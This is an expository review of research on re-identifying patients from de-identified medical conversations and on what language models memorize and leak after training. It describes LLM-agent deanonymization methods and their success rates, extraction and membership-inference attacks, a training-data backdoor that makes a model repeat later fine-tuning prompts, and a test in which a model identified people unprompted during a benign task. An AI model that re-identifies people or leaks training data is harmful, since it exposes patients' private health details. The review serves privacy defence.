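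Background knowledge made far more difference than reasoning or voting. Patients are most at risk when the same story appears elsewhere, such as in a public post about an illness. However, the percentages measure how many details were restored, and a restored date or town may not identify the person. The model had only four billion parameters, so a larger one would probably restore more.

### Measuring risk in a whole population

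Recall, the share of identifying details that a tool catches, counts a missed birth date and a missed sex equally, although the birth date is far more revealing. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how precisely the remaining details identify one person in the US population. The researchers took real combinations of details such as birth date, occupation and marital status from census survey data, then had GPT-4.1 write conversations around them. About a third of these conversations were medical appointments.

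After a de-identification tool processed each conversation, GPT-4.1 tried to infer the details. The researchers counted a person as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, or if its correct guesses gave more than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person from the population. In *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI*, Chew, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a Malaysian version of the test and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the attacker. The table shows the percentage of people re-identified in the English-language conversations, grouped by how they mentioned the details.

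| Country and tool | Plainly | In an unusual form | By implication only |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, no tool | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| United States, Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| United States, GPT-4.1 | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Malaysia, no tool | 100% | 91% | 35% |
| Malaysia, Presidio | 40% | 50% | 2% |
| Malaysia, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 24% | 7% |

Both language models in the table used the same instructions, written by Anthropic. With different instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 reduced the figure for implied details in Malaysia to 1%. The conversations in the last column contained no direct identifiers, so those figures show what quasi-identifiers alone can reveal.

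The Malaysian results suggest that good tools can remove most of this risk, but the American results are much less encouraging. The two tests differ in their attackers, populations and conversations, so it's hard to say why their results differ. Both tests also used people whose details were almost unique, so the chance of correct identification was above 90% before any details were removed. The rates for a typical patient would be lower.

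Krčo and colleagues also tested a tool that repeatedly rewrites a text in response to a simulated attacker. When they told the tool exactly which details to hide, re-identification based on plainly stated details fell to 2%, compared with 56% when they gave it a generic list taken from Presidio. A hospital can put age and occupation on such a list, but it's unlikely to anticipate unusual details such as a ferry fire.

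### Searching the web

A model with web search can look for a person without a database of candidates. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, took the 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work and had a model search for the publications. It found the right publication for six of them, taking about four minutes and less than $0.50 per interview. Some of the publications were theses with a single author, so finding them identified the scientist.

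In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues estimated that their system named 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection. They also tested it on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names and links from summaries of their posts. The system named 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, and it cost $1 to $4 per person. All 338 had linked their forum accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

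*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) went back to all 1,250 interviews and verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. This rate is a better guide to the risk for ordinary professionals than the result for 24 scientists with publications. Because nobody could confirm the interviewees' real identities, Wen and Li also created 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. The five best systems named 47% to 48% of these people.

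Six of the systems with web search were correct 89% to 97% of the time when they marked an answer as high confidence. An attacker could therefore run one of these systems on thousands of transcripts, keep only the high-confidence answers and be right about most of them. The simulated attacker in the NYU study couldn't do this.

Masking names did little to stop these searches. Wen and Li ran Presidio on 143 transcripts that at least one system had already traced to a person. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one system still identified the person in 85% of the transcripts. The clues were mostly ordinary phrases, such as a job combined with a project and a period of time. With the search tool turned off, three models still identified the person in 15% to 28% of the original 822 transcripts from what they had learned in training.

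None of these people were patients, and most had a professional presence online. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing ordinary private life, using search histories that AOL released in 2006 with numbers in place of users' names. The researchers excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names, then chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests. A Gemini model with web access named 10 people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because the researchers had picked promising cases from about 1.6 million histories, a random sample would have given a much lower rate.

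Ko and colleagues found that models sometimes identify people without being asked. In a test with artificial data, Claude 4.5 linked an anonymous record to the right person in 16 of 20 cases while doing a benign analysis task. A contractor who asks a web-connected model to check a transcript could therefore learn the patient's name by accident.

Such a model could easily trace Ruth's message to her. A fire on a ferry would probably make the local news, and an article about it would give the island's name and an approximate date for the message, two details that Safe Harbor is meant to remove. A second search, for a farrier on that island, could lead to Ruth's business page. The NYU attack would work much less well on this message because its six attributes don't include occupation or local events.

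Dan Osei's reply is much safer by itself because the details it mentions, which are swollen hands, a brother with lupus and an antibody test, are of little use as search terms. But anyone who has already identified Ruth can learn of her brother's illness from either her message or Dan's reply.

### Starting from a known person

Some attackers already know whom they are looking for. A neighbour who gets hold of the dataset could search it for the ferry fire, find Ruth's message and learn about her symptoms. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of attack in *A False Sense of Privacy*, using MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions that describe patients. They gave a search program three reworded facts about a patient, had it find the most similar de-identified description, and checked how much of the original information that description revealed. After a commercial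 Microsoft tool had removed identifiers, 74% of the information was still available.

The patients come from exam questions, and the three facts came from the same descriptions that the program was searching for. Much of the 74% is medical content that de-identification is supposed to preserve. Even so, the result shows that removing names doesn't prevent someone who knows a few facts about a patient from finding the rest. In real life, this person would most likely be a relative, colleague or former partner, and would not need a model or a database.

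### How much risk is acceptable

Supporters of de-identification argue that re-identification attacks are rare in practice and that a proper assessment keeps the risk low. Datavant's *Patient Privacy in the Age of Large Language Models* argues for de-identifying training data in particular. In its example, a health system reduces the risk of re-identification and satisfies HIPAA by de-identifying primary care notes before a developer uses them to train a summarisation tool.

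The best-known evidence for this view is a 2011 review by El Emam and colleagues of 14 published re-identification attacks. On average, the attacks identified about a quarter of the records, but only two targeted data that met an existing de-identification standard, and only one of those two involved health data. In that test, researchers tried to match about 15,000 Safe Harbor records to a commercial database and correctly identified two people, or 0.013%.

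According to IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, Sweeney later correctly named 25% of the participants in another dataset that met Safe Harbor, nearly 2,000 times the earlier rate. Meeting the standard is evidently a poor indicator of the risk in a particular dataset, which also depends on what else it contains and what an attacker can compare it with.

The older re-identification tests used tables rather than conversations, and they came before language models that can search the web. The low number of known attacks is weak evidence of low risk, since someone who identifies a patient in order to harass or blackmail them is unlikely to publish the method. But most of the new attacks rely on complete databases, specially chosen texts or people who are easy to find online, and supporters of de-identification can fairly say that none of them establishes a high risk for a typical patient.

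Part of the dispute is about what number counts as low, because HIPAA doesn't give one. Krčo and colleagues took their one-in-five limit from guidance that requires each combination of details to fit at least five people, and they cite the United Nations humanitarian office's stricter limit of 5%. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a study of medical AI systems that share patient information with outside models, treats a patient as re-identifiable if ten or fewer people in a registry of 205,504 emergency patients match the details. It borrows this limit from the US agency that runs Medicare, which doesn't publish counts below eleven. Jiang and colleagues argue that even 0.34% could be unacceptable for people with rare conditions.

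These figures can't be compared directly because the rule of five limits the risk to each individual, while 0.34% is an average over all patients. Suppose a dataset covers 10,000 people, of whom 34 are certain to be identified and the rest face no risk. The average risk is 0.34%, well below every limit in the previous paragraph, but those 34 people have no protection. Someone with a common cold and an office job adds almost nothing to the average, but Ruth could be one of the 34.

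Looking for the most exposed patients would therefore be more useful than calculating an average. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) proposes running a web-searching model on each transcript to find which details identify the patient, then rewriting those details. In Ruth's message, an editor could delete the mention of the ferry fire and change "I'm still the only farrier on the island and I can't grip a hammer" to "I work with my hands and I can't grip a hammer". Dan's question about morning stiffness would still make sense, and a web search would find little. Ruth's family might still recognise her from her swollen hands and her brother's lupus, but deleting those details would remove the reason for the antibody test.

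## What models memorize from medical records

Someone who has a trained model but not its training transcripts can trace Ruth Calloway only if the model outputs something from her message. Researchers have tested how much medical text models memorize, but nearly always with clinicians' notes rather than conversations. Their results range from almost no memorization to copied text in 96% of outputs. Much of this variation comes from differences in what they counted as memorized and how much they assumed an attacker already knew.

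### How researchers measure memorization

The usual test for memorization gives a model the beginning of a training text and checks whether it continues with the rest. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a passage as extractable with k tokens of context if the model reproduces it exactly when given k tokens that come directly before it in the training data, always picking the most probable next token. The paper uses passages of 50 tokens, or about 25 words.

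Always picking the most probable token makes copying more likely than it is in ordinary use. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 95%, this method reproduces the whole passage, which therefore counts as memorized. A chatbot that samples tokens according to those probabilities would reproduce it in only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of attempts.

A model can complete some predictable passages without having seen them. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages that Carlini and colleagues took from a collection it had not trained on, and most of those it completed were number sequences or common phrases. A model of similar size that had trained on the collection completed 40%. This completion test also misses a memorized passage if the model changes a single word or the tester doesn't supply the right opening.

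Researchers can instead have the model generate long passages and search them for runs of consecutive tokens (n-grams) that also appear in the training text. Medical studies usually look for runs of 30 or 50 tokens. This catches copied text wherever it appears, but a detail like "my brother has lupus" is too short to count. To catch short details, researchers can mark where each identifier appears in the training text and test whether the model restores it, as *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) does with German clinical letters.

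Normalized edit distance allows for small changes. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text:

distance = edits / length of longer text

Suppose a model changes Ruth's "I'm still the only farrier on the island" to "I'm now the only farrier on this island". Two of the eight words differ, so the distance is 0.25, and most people would call it a copy. Changing "tested positive for HIV" to "tested negative for HIV" also gives a distance of 0.25, although it reverses the meaning. "Nobody else here shoes horses" would score as very different from Ruth's sentence but expose her just as much.

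Models produce near-copies of training text often enough to matter. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) found up to twice as many possible cases of memorization with scores based on shared words and phrases as with exact matching. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, models are more likely to produce slightly altered copies when a developer blocks exact ones.

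None of these tests shows that the model learned the text from a particular record. Counterfactual memorization, which *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) introduced, compares models trained with and without an example x:

mem(x) = average score on x when training included x − average score on x when training left x out

The score can be the model's accuracy on x or the log probability it gives x. A stock phrase gets a value near zero because a model can learn it from other documents. The method takes a lot of compute, and the original experiments used 400 models, according to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024).

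Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a substitute that takes less computation and needs only one model. They check whether the ending of a passage is much more probable after its own opening than after other openings from the training data. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the passages that earlier methods had labelled memorized failed this check and were probably common text.

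Counterfactual memorization can also underestimate how much a model has memorized. If Ruth mentions her brother's lupus in six messages, leaving one message out of training changes little, because the model can still learn about it from the other five. A fair comparison would leave out everything about her.

For membership inference, a common method is to compare the model with a reference model that trained on similar text but not on the record in question:

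score = log P(record | model) − log P(record | reference model)

A high score suggests that the record was in the training data, but the attack reveals no text that the attacker doesn't already have.

A model's output can also reveal a fact without copying any text, for example by listing HIV drugs among a patient's medicines. Researchers can measure this by having a person or another language model check whether each output reveals a given diagnosis. This method finds only facts the researchers thought to look for. It also needs a comparison with patients outside the training data, because a model can sometimes predict a diagnosis from a patient's age and sex.

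### Repetition, model size and epochs

Each time a model trains on a passage, it becomes slightly more likely to generate that passage. Common phrases are reinforced by thousands of documents, but a detail about one patient is reinforced only by the documents that mention it. Whether the model memorizes that detail therefore depends partly on how often those documents repeat it and on the number of epochs, or complete passes through the data. Larger models can store more details that don't fit any general pattern.

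Carlini and colleagues measured some of these effects in models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Memorization rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of repetitions, and a tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages extracted. Longer openings also increased extraction, with the largest model completing 33% of the test passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. These percentages are much higher than for typical text because the researchers deliberately included many repeated passages. The models did reproduce passages that occurred only a few times, but rarely.

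Medical records are repetitive because clinicians often start a new note by copying parts of the last one. If Dan Osei wrote "brother has lupus" in Ruth's family history, the line could reappear in the note for every later visit. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026) used a collection with an average of 14 notes per patient. A line copied into all 14 would pass through the model 42 times in three epochs of training.

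In that study, 37.5% of the memorized passages that were medically revealing and unique to one patient appeared in more than one of the patient's notes. This fits the idea that copying increases memorization but doesn't prove it, because we don't know how often the passages the model didn't memorize were repeated. Removing duplicate documents would not solve the problem, because two notes can share a paragraph and differ everywhere else.

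Dialogue may contain less word-for-word repetition because patients don't usually paste old messages into new ones. Developers can reintroduce repetition by attaching a chart summary to each of a patient's conversations, as Seegmiller and colleagues did with portal messages.

### Early tests on clinical models

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) asked whether a hospital could safely release a model trained on notes that identify patients. They took MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified intensive-care records, and replaced the missing names with invented ones. They trained BERT, which learns by filling in blanks, on 1.2 million notes and prompted it to complete sentences such as "Mr. John Doe is a patient with ___".

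The model ranked a condition that the patient had above one they didn't have 61% of the time. Ranking conditions by how common they were, without using the patient's name, did so 93% of the time. Putting the patient's name in front of every sentence before training barely changed the model's score, though the model did seem to retain some of those names. When the researchers had it generate text and ranked the names it produced, 84 of the top 100 belonged to patients in the notes, compared with 34 for a BERT model not trained on the notes.

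Lehman and colleagues warned that their attacks were simple and that a model designed to write text might memorize more. Names were also rare in the original notes, and a patient's surname appeared in only 0.3% of sentences.

A better attack on the same models found much more evidence of memorization. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish short passages in the model's training data from passages in other MIMIC-III notes. An attack that used only the clinical model had an AUC of 0.66. Comparing the clinical model with a reference model trained on biomedical papers raised the AUC to 0.90. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of outside passages, the comparison raised the share of training passages correctly identified from 16% to 79%. Combining all of a patient's notes gave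 an AUC of 0.99.

These findings are compatible with those of Lehman and colleagues. The model had retained enough for someone with a passage to tell whether it was in the training data, but an attacker who knew only a patient's name could not get the patient's diagnosis from the model. A clinic employee with a copy of Ruth's message could therefore learn whether a developer had used it.

Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, measured how much more often an attack flags passages as training data when they were in the training set than when they were not. The gap was largest for GPT-2, at about 7 percentage points, and smallest for a smaller relative of BERT. None of their attacks used a reference model, which may explain why the leakage looked low. They also found that the gap grew with more training epochs, and that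 patients with rarer combinations of diseases were generally easier to detect. Patients who are easy to recognise from their illnesses may therefore also be the easiest to detect in a model's training data.

### Newer medical models

Li and colleagues studied models that developers had adapted to medicine through continued pretraining, which means training an existing model to predict the next word in specialised text. They prompted one of these models, Meditron, with the first 50 tokens of clinical guidelines from its training data. The 7-billion-parameter version reproduced a run of at least 30 tokens for 10.5% of the guidelines, and the 70-billion-parameter version did so for 21.8%. The general-purpose model underlying the smaller version did so for 1.2%.

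Memorizing a guideline can be useful, and much of the copied text was trivial. The researchers read 400 passages copied from the guidelines, and 192 of them were the same website disclaimer.

Later training removed little of this material. Li and colleagues compared the passages that the smaller Meditron reproduced before and after fine-tuning on medical exam questions. With 500-token openings, both versions reproduced 87% of the guideline passages that either one did, which the researchers describe as up to 87% of memorized content surviving. The share of the original passages that survived was higher, about 93%, because the 87% figure also counts passages that only the fine-tuned version reproduced in its total. With 50-token openings, the share was about 79%.

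These were public guidelines, and the results could differ for private notes. Still, a developer who trains a model on identified notes can't assume that later training on harmless material will erase them.

The researchers also fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters on records of 10,000 patients admitted through emergency departments in Yale's hospital system. The models learned to list each patient's diagnoses from the history of the illness and laboratory results in the record. After training, one of the models, Llama-3-Instruct, gave a correct top diagnosis for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6%.

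Fine-tuning also increased copying. Given a 50-token opening, Med-Llama-3 reproduced a run of 30 tokens for 4.6% of the records, up from none before fine-tuning. With a 500-token opening, the rate was 30.5%, but it was already 8.8% before the model was fine-tuned on the records, presumably because a long opening makes the rest easier to predict.

Stopping training when diagnostic accuracy peaked, at the seventh epoch, would have avoided only part of the memorization. Copying had already risen substantially by the third or fourth epoch. With 100-token openings, the model copied from 7.5% of records after the seventh epoch and 11.6% after the tenth.

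In 10,000 outputs from the fine-tuned Llama-3-Instruct, Li and colleagues found 3,192 identifiers that matched the patients' records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Not all of these matches show that the model memorized patients' details, because the names include those of clinicians who signed reports, and a model can guess an age or repeat one from the opening. A count for the same model before fine-tuning would show how many identifiers came from memory.

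The researchers also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records and found 128 sensitive details that their detection software had missed or was not designed to find. They classed 30 of these as missed identifiers, but 23 of those were the patient's gender, which Safe Harbor allows hospitals to keep. The other 98 included drug and alcohol use, a father's death and daughters who had described their parents' illnesses. Such details would probably remain in de-identified training data.

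### What attackers with different knowledge can learn

Most of these tests assume that an attacker already has part of the patient's record. Ronaghi and colleagues instead asked what a stranger, a relative or a billing clerk could learn. They continued pretraining Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, for three epochs on 378,035 identified notes from 26,948 patients of 192 small American family practices. Every patient's record contained at least one of six sensitive entries: anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder, HIV or an abortion.

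The researchers gave the model different amounts of information about a patient and had it write a clinical note. GPT-5 then judged whether the note disclosed the diagnosis. In a manual check, 19 of 51 positive verdicts were wrong, mostly because GPT-5 had inferred a diagnosis from symptoms alone. The researchers reviewed all 1,084 positive verdicts on the model's notes by hand and reversed 890 of them.

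The test for each diagnosis included 200 patients from the training data, about half of whom had the diagnosis, and 200 patients from outside the training data. The two groups were matched on age, sex and number of notes. The table gives the AUC for the training patients.

| What the attacker knows | Abortion | HIV | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
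| The same, plus name | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Appointment details | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Appointment details and reason for the visit | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Appointment details, reason and history of the illness | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.58 |

The appointment details were the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the latest visit, the clinician's name and the location of the practice. A family member could read most of these on an appointment reminder. For similar patients outside the training data, the AUC with these details was 0.29 lower for abortion and 0.32 lower for HIV, so most of the disclosure came from memorized records. With only the public details in the first row, being in the training data made no difference on average.

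The rates published by Ronaghi and colleagues imply that the model correctly revealed HIV for about 31 of the 91 patients who had it, and an abortion for about 58 of the 101 who had had one. It never wrongly attributed HIV to a patient in this test. The AUC of 0.82 for HIV is not the share of patients with HIV whose condition the model revealed. Ronaghi and colleagues calculated AUC only from notes that mentioned the condition in some way, and for HIV there were 62 such notes from 200 patients.

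That perfect record might not hold in an ordinary practice. Nearly half of the tested patients had HIV, compared with 0.9% of patients in the training data. A test with 109 HIV-negative patients could easily miss a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, among 10,000 patients, 90 of whom had HIV, the model would correctly reveal about 31 cases and falsely attribute HIV to about 99 people. An attacker who trusted these results would be wrong about three times in four, and the false disclosures could harm those 99 people.

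The model copied text much more often than it revealed a diagnosis. When it was given the appointment details, 95.9% of its notes contained at least one run of 30 tokens from the patient's own records. These notes drew on an average of 2.8 different records, so details of the latest visit could lead the model to reproduce text from earlier ones.

However, 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as section headings or "negative for chest pain, shortness of breath". In the part of the note that lists symptoms by body system, the share was about 87.5%. One stock sentence of 30 tokens is enough to count a note towards the 95.9%, even if it reveals nothing about the patient. Of the copied passages, 45% also appeared in other patients' notes, some in those of more than 8,000 people.

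The large jump between the third and fourth rows may be due partly to the format of the prompts, as well as to what the attacker knew. The appointment prompts imitated the opening of a real note, whereas the prompts in the rows above listed facts about the patient and ended with "patient note:". A model is more likely to continue memorized text when a prompt looks like the training data. An attacker who knew the format of the practice's notes might therefore get more from a name and a few public facts than the table shows.

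Some choices probably made leakage worse than it would be in a typical product. The notes still contained names and dates, and the choice of patients gave the model unusually many notes about sensitive conditions. Training also continued past the first epoch, although the model's predictions on new patients' notes got worse over the next two, so a developer tracking that measure would have stopped earlier.

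The researchers tested the model before any post-training, the stage at which developers teach it to answer users and refuse some requests. Post-training could make the model less likely to continue a note word for word but more likely to answer direct questions about a patient. Memorization of question-and-answer data and preference pairs needs separate tests.

### What removing names would change

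De-identification normally removes everything in the appointment prompt. If the training notes had contained tags in place of these details, Ruth's name and date of birth would not have matched anything the model had learned, and the most successful attack in the study would probably have failed. Ronaghi and colleagues did not test this. The attack might still work for patients whose names the software missed, especially if it missed the same name in many notes.

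Removing names does not prevent a model from memorizing the rest of the text. Li and colleagues also tested Me-LLaMA, a 13-billion-parameter medical model trained on the de-identified MIMIC-III notes. Given the first 50 tokens of a note, it reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens in 15.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the general-purpose model it was built from. This is the most direct evidence here that models memorize de-identified clinical text. Li and colleagues did not report how much of the reproduced text came from templates, so the share that would reveal anything about a patient could be much smaller.

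Membership inference would probably work almost as well without names. Mireshghallah and colleagues attacked a model trained on notes with invented names, but only about one note in ten mentioned the patient's name, so the attack's AUC of 0.90 must have come mainly from other words in the notes. The AUC rose to 0.96 for a model trained with the patient's name in front of every passage, but the test passages from outside the training data had no added names, so the attack may have partly detected the difference in format.

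Replacing real names with false ones would stop an attacker from using Ruth's real name to prompt the model for her details. But if the software gave her the same false name in every record, the model could still learn that those records belong together. It might then produce her trade, her symptoms and her brother's lupus in a single note under the false name, and an attacker could try to identify her by searching the web for the island's only farrier.

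An attacker could also put the trade or the ferry fire into a prompt. The poor results with public details, including occupation, suggest this would usually fail, though a rare phrase might work better than an ordinary job title. Ruth may mention the ferry fire only once, so the model is less likely to memorize it than her brother's lupus, which could reappear in every note. But the lupus would be much less useful for finding her.

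## What leaks after supervised fine-tuning on conversations

A model that trains on clinicians' notes learns to predict every word of them. When developers fine-tune a medical assistant on conversations, they usually train it to produce only the clinician's side. This gives some protection to what patients say, but how much depends on whether the clinician repeats it and on what de-identification removed from each side.

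### Which words the training covers

Written out token by token, the SFT loss shows which words the model learns to produce:

loss = −Σ mₜ × log P(tokenₜ | all earlier tokens)

The sum runs over the whole conversation. The mask mₜ is usually 1 for tokens in the assistant's replies and 0 for everything else, including the user's messages. In a conversation between Ruth Calloway and Dan Osei, Dan's turns are treated as the assistant's replies.

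Ruth's message can still leave a trace in the model, because each update changes the parameters that process her message as well as those that produce Dan's reply. But the loss does not reward the model for writing "I'm still the only farrier on the island" unless the developer sets the mask to 1 for every turn.

| Detail | Who mentions it | Loss covers replies only | Loss covers every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
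| Swollen hands | Ruth and Dan | Trained directly | Trained directly, twice |
| Brother's lupus | Ruth and Dan | Trained directly | Trained directly, twice |
| Antibody test | Dan | Trained directly | Trained directly |
| Ferry fire | Ruth | Context only | Trained directly |
| Only farrier on the island | Ruth | Context only | Trained directly |

Training on replies alone therefore leaves out the two details most likely to identify Ruth. Some products can't be trained this way. A simulated patient has to learn patients' turns, and an ambient scribe learns to write the note, which might list Ruth's occupation.

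Evidence is mixed on how well leaving prompts out of the training loss protects details that appear only in those prompts. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes an attack in which a backdoor makes a model repeat the prompts from later fine-tuning. Extraction became infeasible when the loss left out the prompts. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for an attack that relies on poisoned training data, leaving out the prompts reduced near-verbatim copying but did not end it. Neither test used medical text, and both attacks require someone to tamper with the model or its data beforehand.

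*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* comes closer to clinical use. The researchers trained seven models to write follow-up plans from German discharge summaries, with patients' names in the input but not in the plans. They then prompted each model with the 50 tokens before a name, plus the name's first letter. Fine-tuning increased recoveries of names in the four smallest models (up to 3 billion parameters) and reduced them in the three larger ones. The largest increase, from 25 to 91, was in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Those 91 recoveries covered 15 different names, the same number as before fine-tuning, and repeated training runs averaged 46 recoveries. Names that appear only in the input can therefore leak, but in this test fine-tuning added little that the original models could not already guess.

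### Details that the clinician repeats

It is only partly right to infer from the table that Ruth's brother's lupus is at greater risk of leaking than her trade. Dan repeats the lupus and the loss covers his words, but a model can predict "lupus" in his reply by copying it from earlier in the conversation, without storing anything about Ruth.

Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), using canaries, invented secrets planted in training data. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model, to classify bank customers' queries. In 64 of the examples, the reply also had to give a customer's name and a random four-digit code. One version of the input showed the code and another had it redacted. After training, the researchers hid the code and checked how highly the model ranked it among all 10,000 possibilities.

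When the input showed the code during training, the model learned almost nothing about it. Even after 64 appearances, the correct code's median rank was worse than 4,300th, close to the 5,000th expected from guessing. When the input hid the code, 16 appearances were enough for the median code to rank first. When the researchers gave the first model a different code in the input, it copied the new one every time.

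The training loss may explain this. Suppose a model gives "lupus" a probability of 0.9 when Ruth's message mentions the illness, but only 0.02 when it doesn't. The word adds 0.1 to the loss in the first case and 3.9 in the second. The model has little left to learn if it can copy the word from her message, but otherwise it has to connect the word to something else in the conversation, such as the patient's name or symptoms.

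Schwarzschild and colleagues also tested inputs that disguised the code, for example as a list of fruits standing for digits. Memorization was then between the two extremes. Clinicians often rephrase what patients tell them, so many details in real replies may also fall in between. The researchers warn that facts about a person may not behave like random codes, and that weak memorization of visible codes does not guarantee privacy.

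These results matter for de-identification, which can easily remove a name from one side of a conversation and miss it on the other. If software replaces "Ruth" with a tag in her message but misses "Ruthie" in Dan's greeting, the model is trained to produce a name that is not in the input, which is the condition that led to the most memorization. The opposite mistake, a name left in Ruth's message but removed from Dan's reply, should be much safer if the loss covers replies only. Reviewers with time to check only part of a dataset would do well to start with the clinicians' turns.

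Clinicians also mention facts from the chart. If Dan refers to a test result from last year and the prompt doesn't include the chart, the model again has to produce a detail it can't copy from the prompt. Adding the chart would let the model copy the result, but it would also put more of Ruth's medical history into the dataset.

### Recovering details about a named person

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) reports the most detailed test of leakage from medical conversations. They took medical and legal questions posted on Reddit, along with the answers, and had a language model add turns in which the user asks for help involving personal details, such as finding a nearby hospital or writing an email to a doctor. The details belonged to invented people, who each appeared in about 2.7 medical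 conversations on average.

Because the loss covers only the assistant's words, Furukawa and Oprea made sure the personal details appeared in its replies. In their sample conversation, the user asks for an email that mentions her date of birth, which she hasn't given, and the assistant fills it in because they assume a chatbot that remembers its users. The canary results suggest that this kind of exchange encourages memorization, so the test probably overstates leakage from conversations in which the clinician only repeats what the patient has said.

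The model tested was Qwen2.5-7B, with all its parameters fine-tuned, as it stood after the fifth epoch, when it predicted new conversations best. The simulated attacker knows a person's name and, in some tests, their symptoms or other background. The attacker asks the model to complete a statement about that person and ranks the possible answers by the probabilities the model gives them, adjusting for cities and dates that the model rates as likely for everyone. Some commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

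The table shows how often the correct answer was among the attacker's 50 best guesses. The researchers left out people from New York and Los Angeles when testing cities, because the model output those two cities for almost anyone even before fine-tuning.

| Model and conversations | Attacker knows | City | Email address | Birth date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | Name | 15.74% | 15.85% | 0.19% |
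| Qwen2.5-7B, legal | Name | 35.95% | 14.88% | 0.39% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | Name | 12.97% | 19.79% | 0.10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | Name and summary of symptoms | 18.12% | 20.95% | 0.91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | Name and redacted conversation | 17.49% | 20.03% | 3.04% |

With five guesses instead of 50, the attacker who knew only a name got the right answer from the medical Qwen model 2.5% of the time for cities, 4.6% for email addresses and 0.1% for birth dates. Someone sending a threatening email could try all 50 addresses, but 50 possible cities are of little use without a way to check them.

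Some of the correct guesses don't result from fine-tuning. Most email addresses contain part of the owner's name, so a model can guess a few without having seen them. In an earlier version of the study, which allowed 100 guesses, Qwen2.5-7B produced the right address from a name 5.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 14.7% after, so roughly a third of the apparent leakage was guesswork. The gain for cities is harder to measure. In one test, a version of Qwen that already followed instructions sometimes offered too few valid cities before fine-tuning, which made the improvement look larger than it was.

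Larger models leaked more in the earlier version. When the attacker knew the person's symptoms, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model revealed birth dates at nearly twice the rate of the 7-billion-parameter model. Details that appeared in more conversations were not consistently easier to recover, although none appeared ten or more times.

### When the attacker has the de-identified copy

The redacted conversation in the last row of the table matters most for de-identified datasets. In this case, the attacker has a conversation with the personal details removed, and the model was trained on the original. This could happen if a hospital fine-tuned a model on identified conversations for its own staff and gave outside researchers a de-identified copy. Anyone with the copy can prompt the model with the text around a missing detail, which can lead the model to fill it in.

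The redacted conversation made little difference for email addresses, which depend mainly on the name. For birth dates, it raised the success rate of the attack on Llama from 0.10% to 3.04%. Guessing explains little of this, since in the Qwen model that already followed instructions, the rate with the redacted conversation was zero before fine-tuning and 2.68% afterwards.

Even so, 3% is a poor result for an attacker who can read the conversation. Safe Harbor lets a hospital leave a patient's age in the record if it is 89 or under. Anyone who knows a patient's age and the date of the conversation can narrow the birth date to 365 days, and 50 random guesses from those would include the right one about 14% of the time. The model has clearly memorized some birth dates, but for many patients an attacker would do better by guessing from the age and the conversation date.

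This attacker also has to know the patient's name already. A stranger with a de-identified dataset usually has the conversation but not the name. Furukawa and Oprea tested that case too in the earlier version. Given the redacted medical conversation, the fine-tuned model included the right name in its 100 best guesses 0.42% of the time, compared with 0.30% before fine-tuning. Searching the web for the ferry fire would be a far better way to find Ruth than asking the model who wrote the message.

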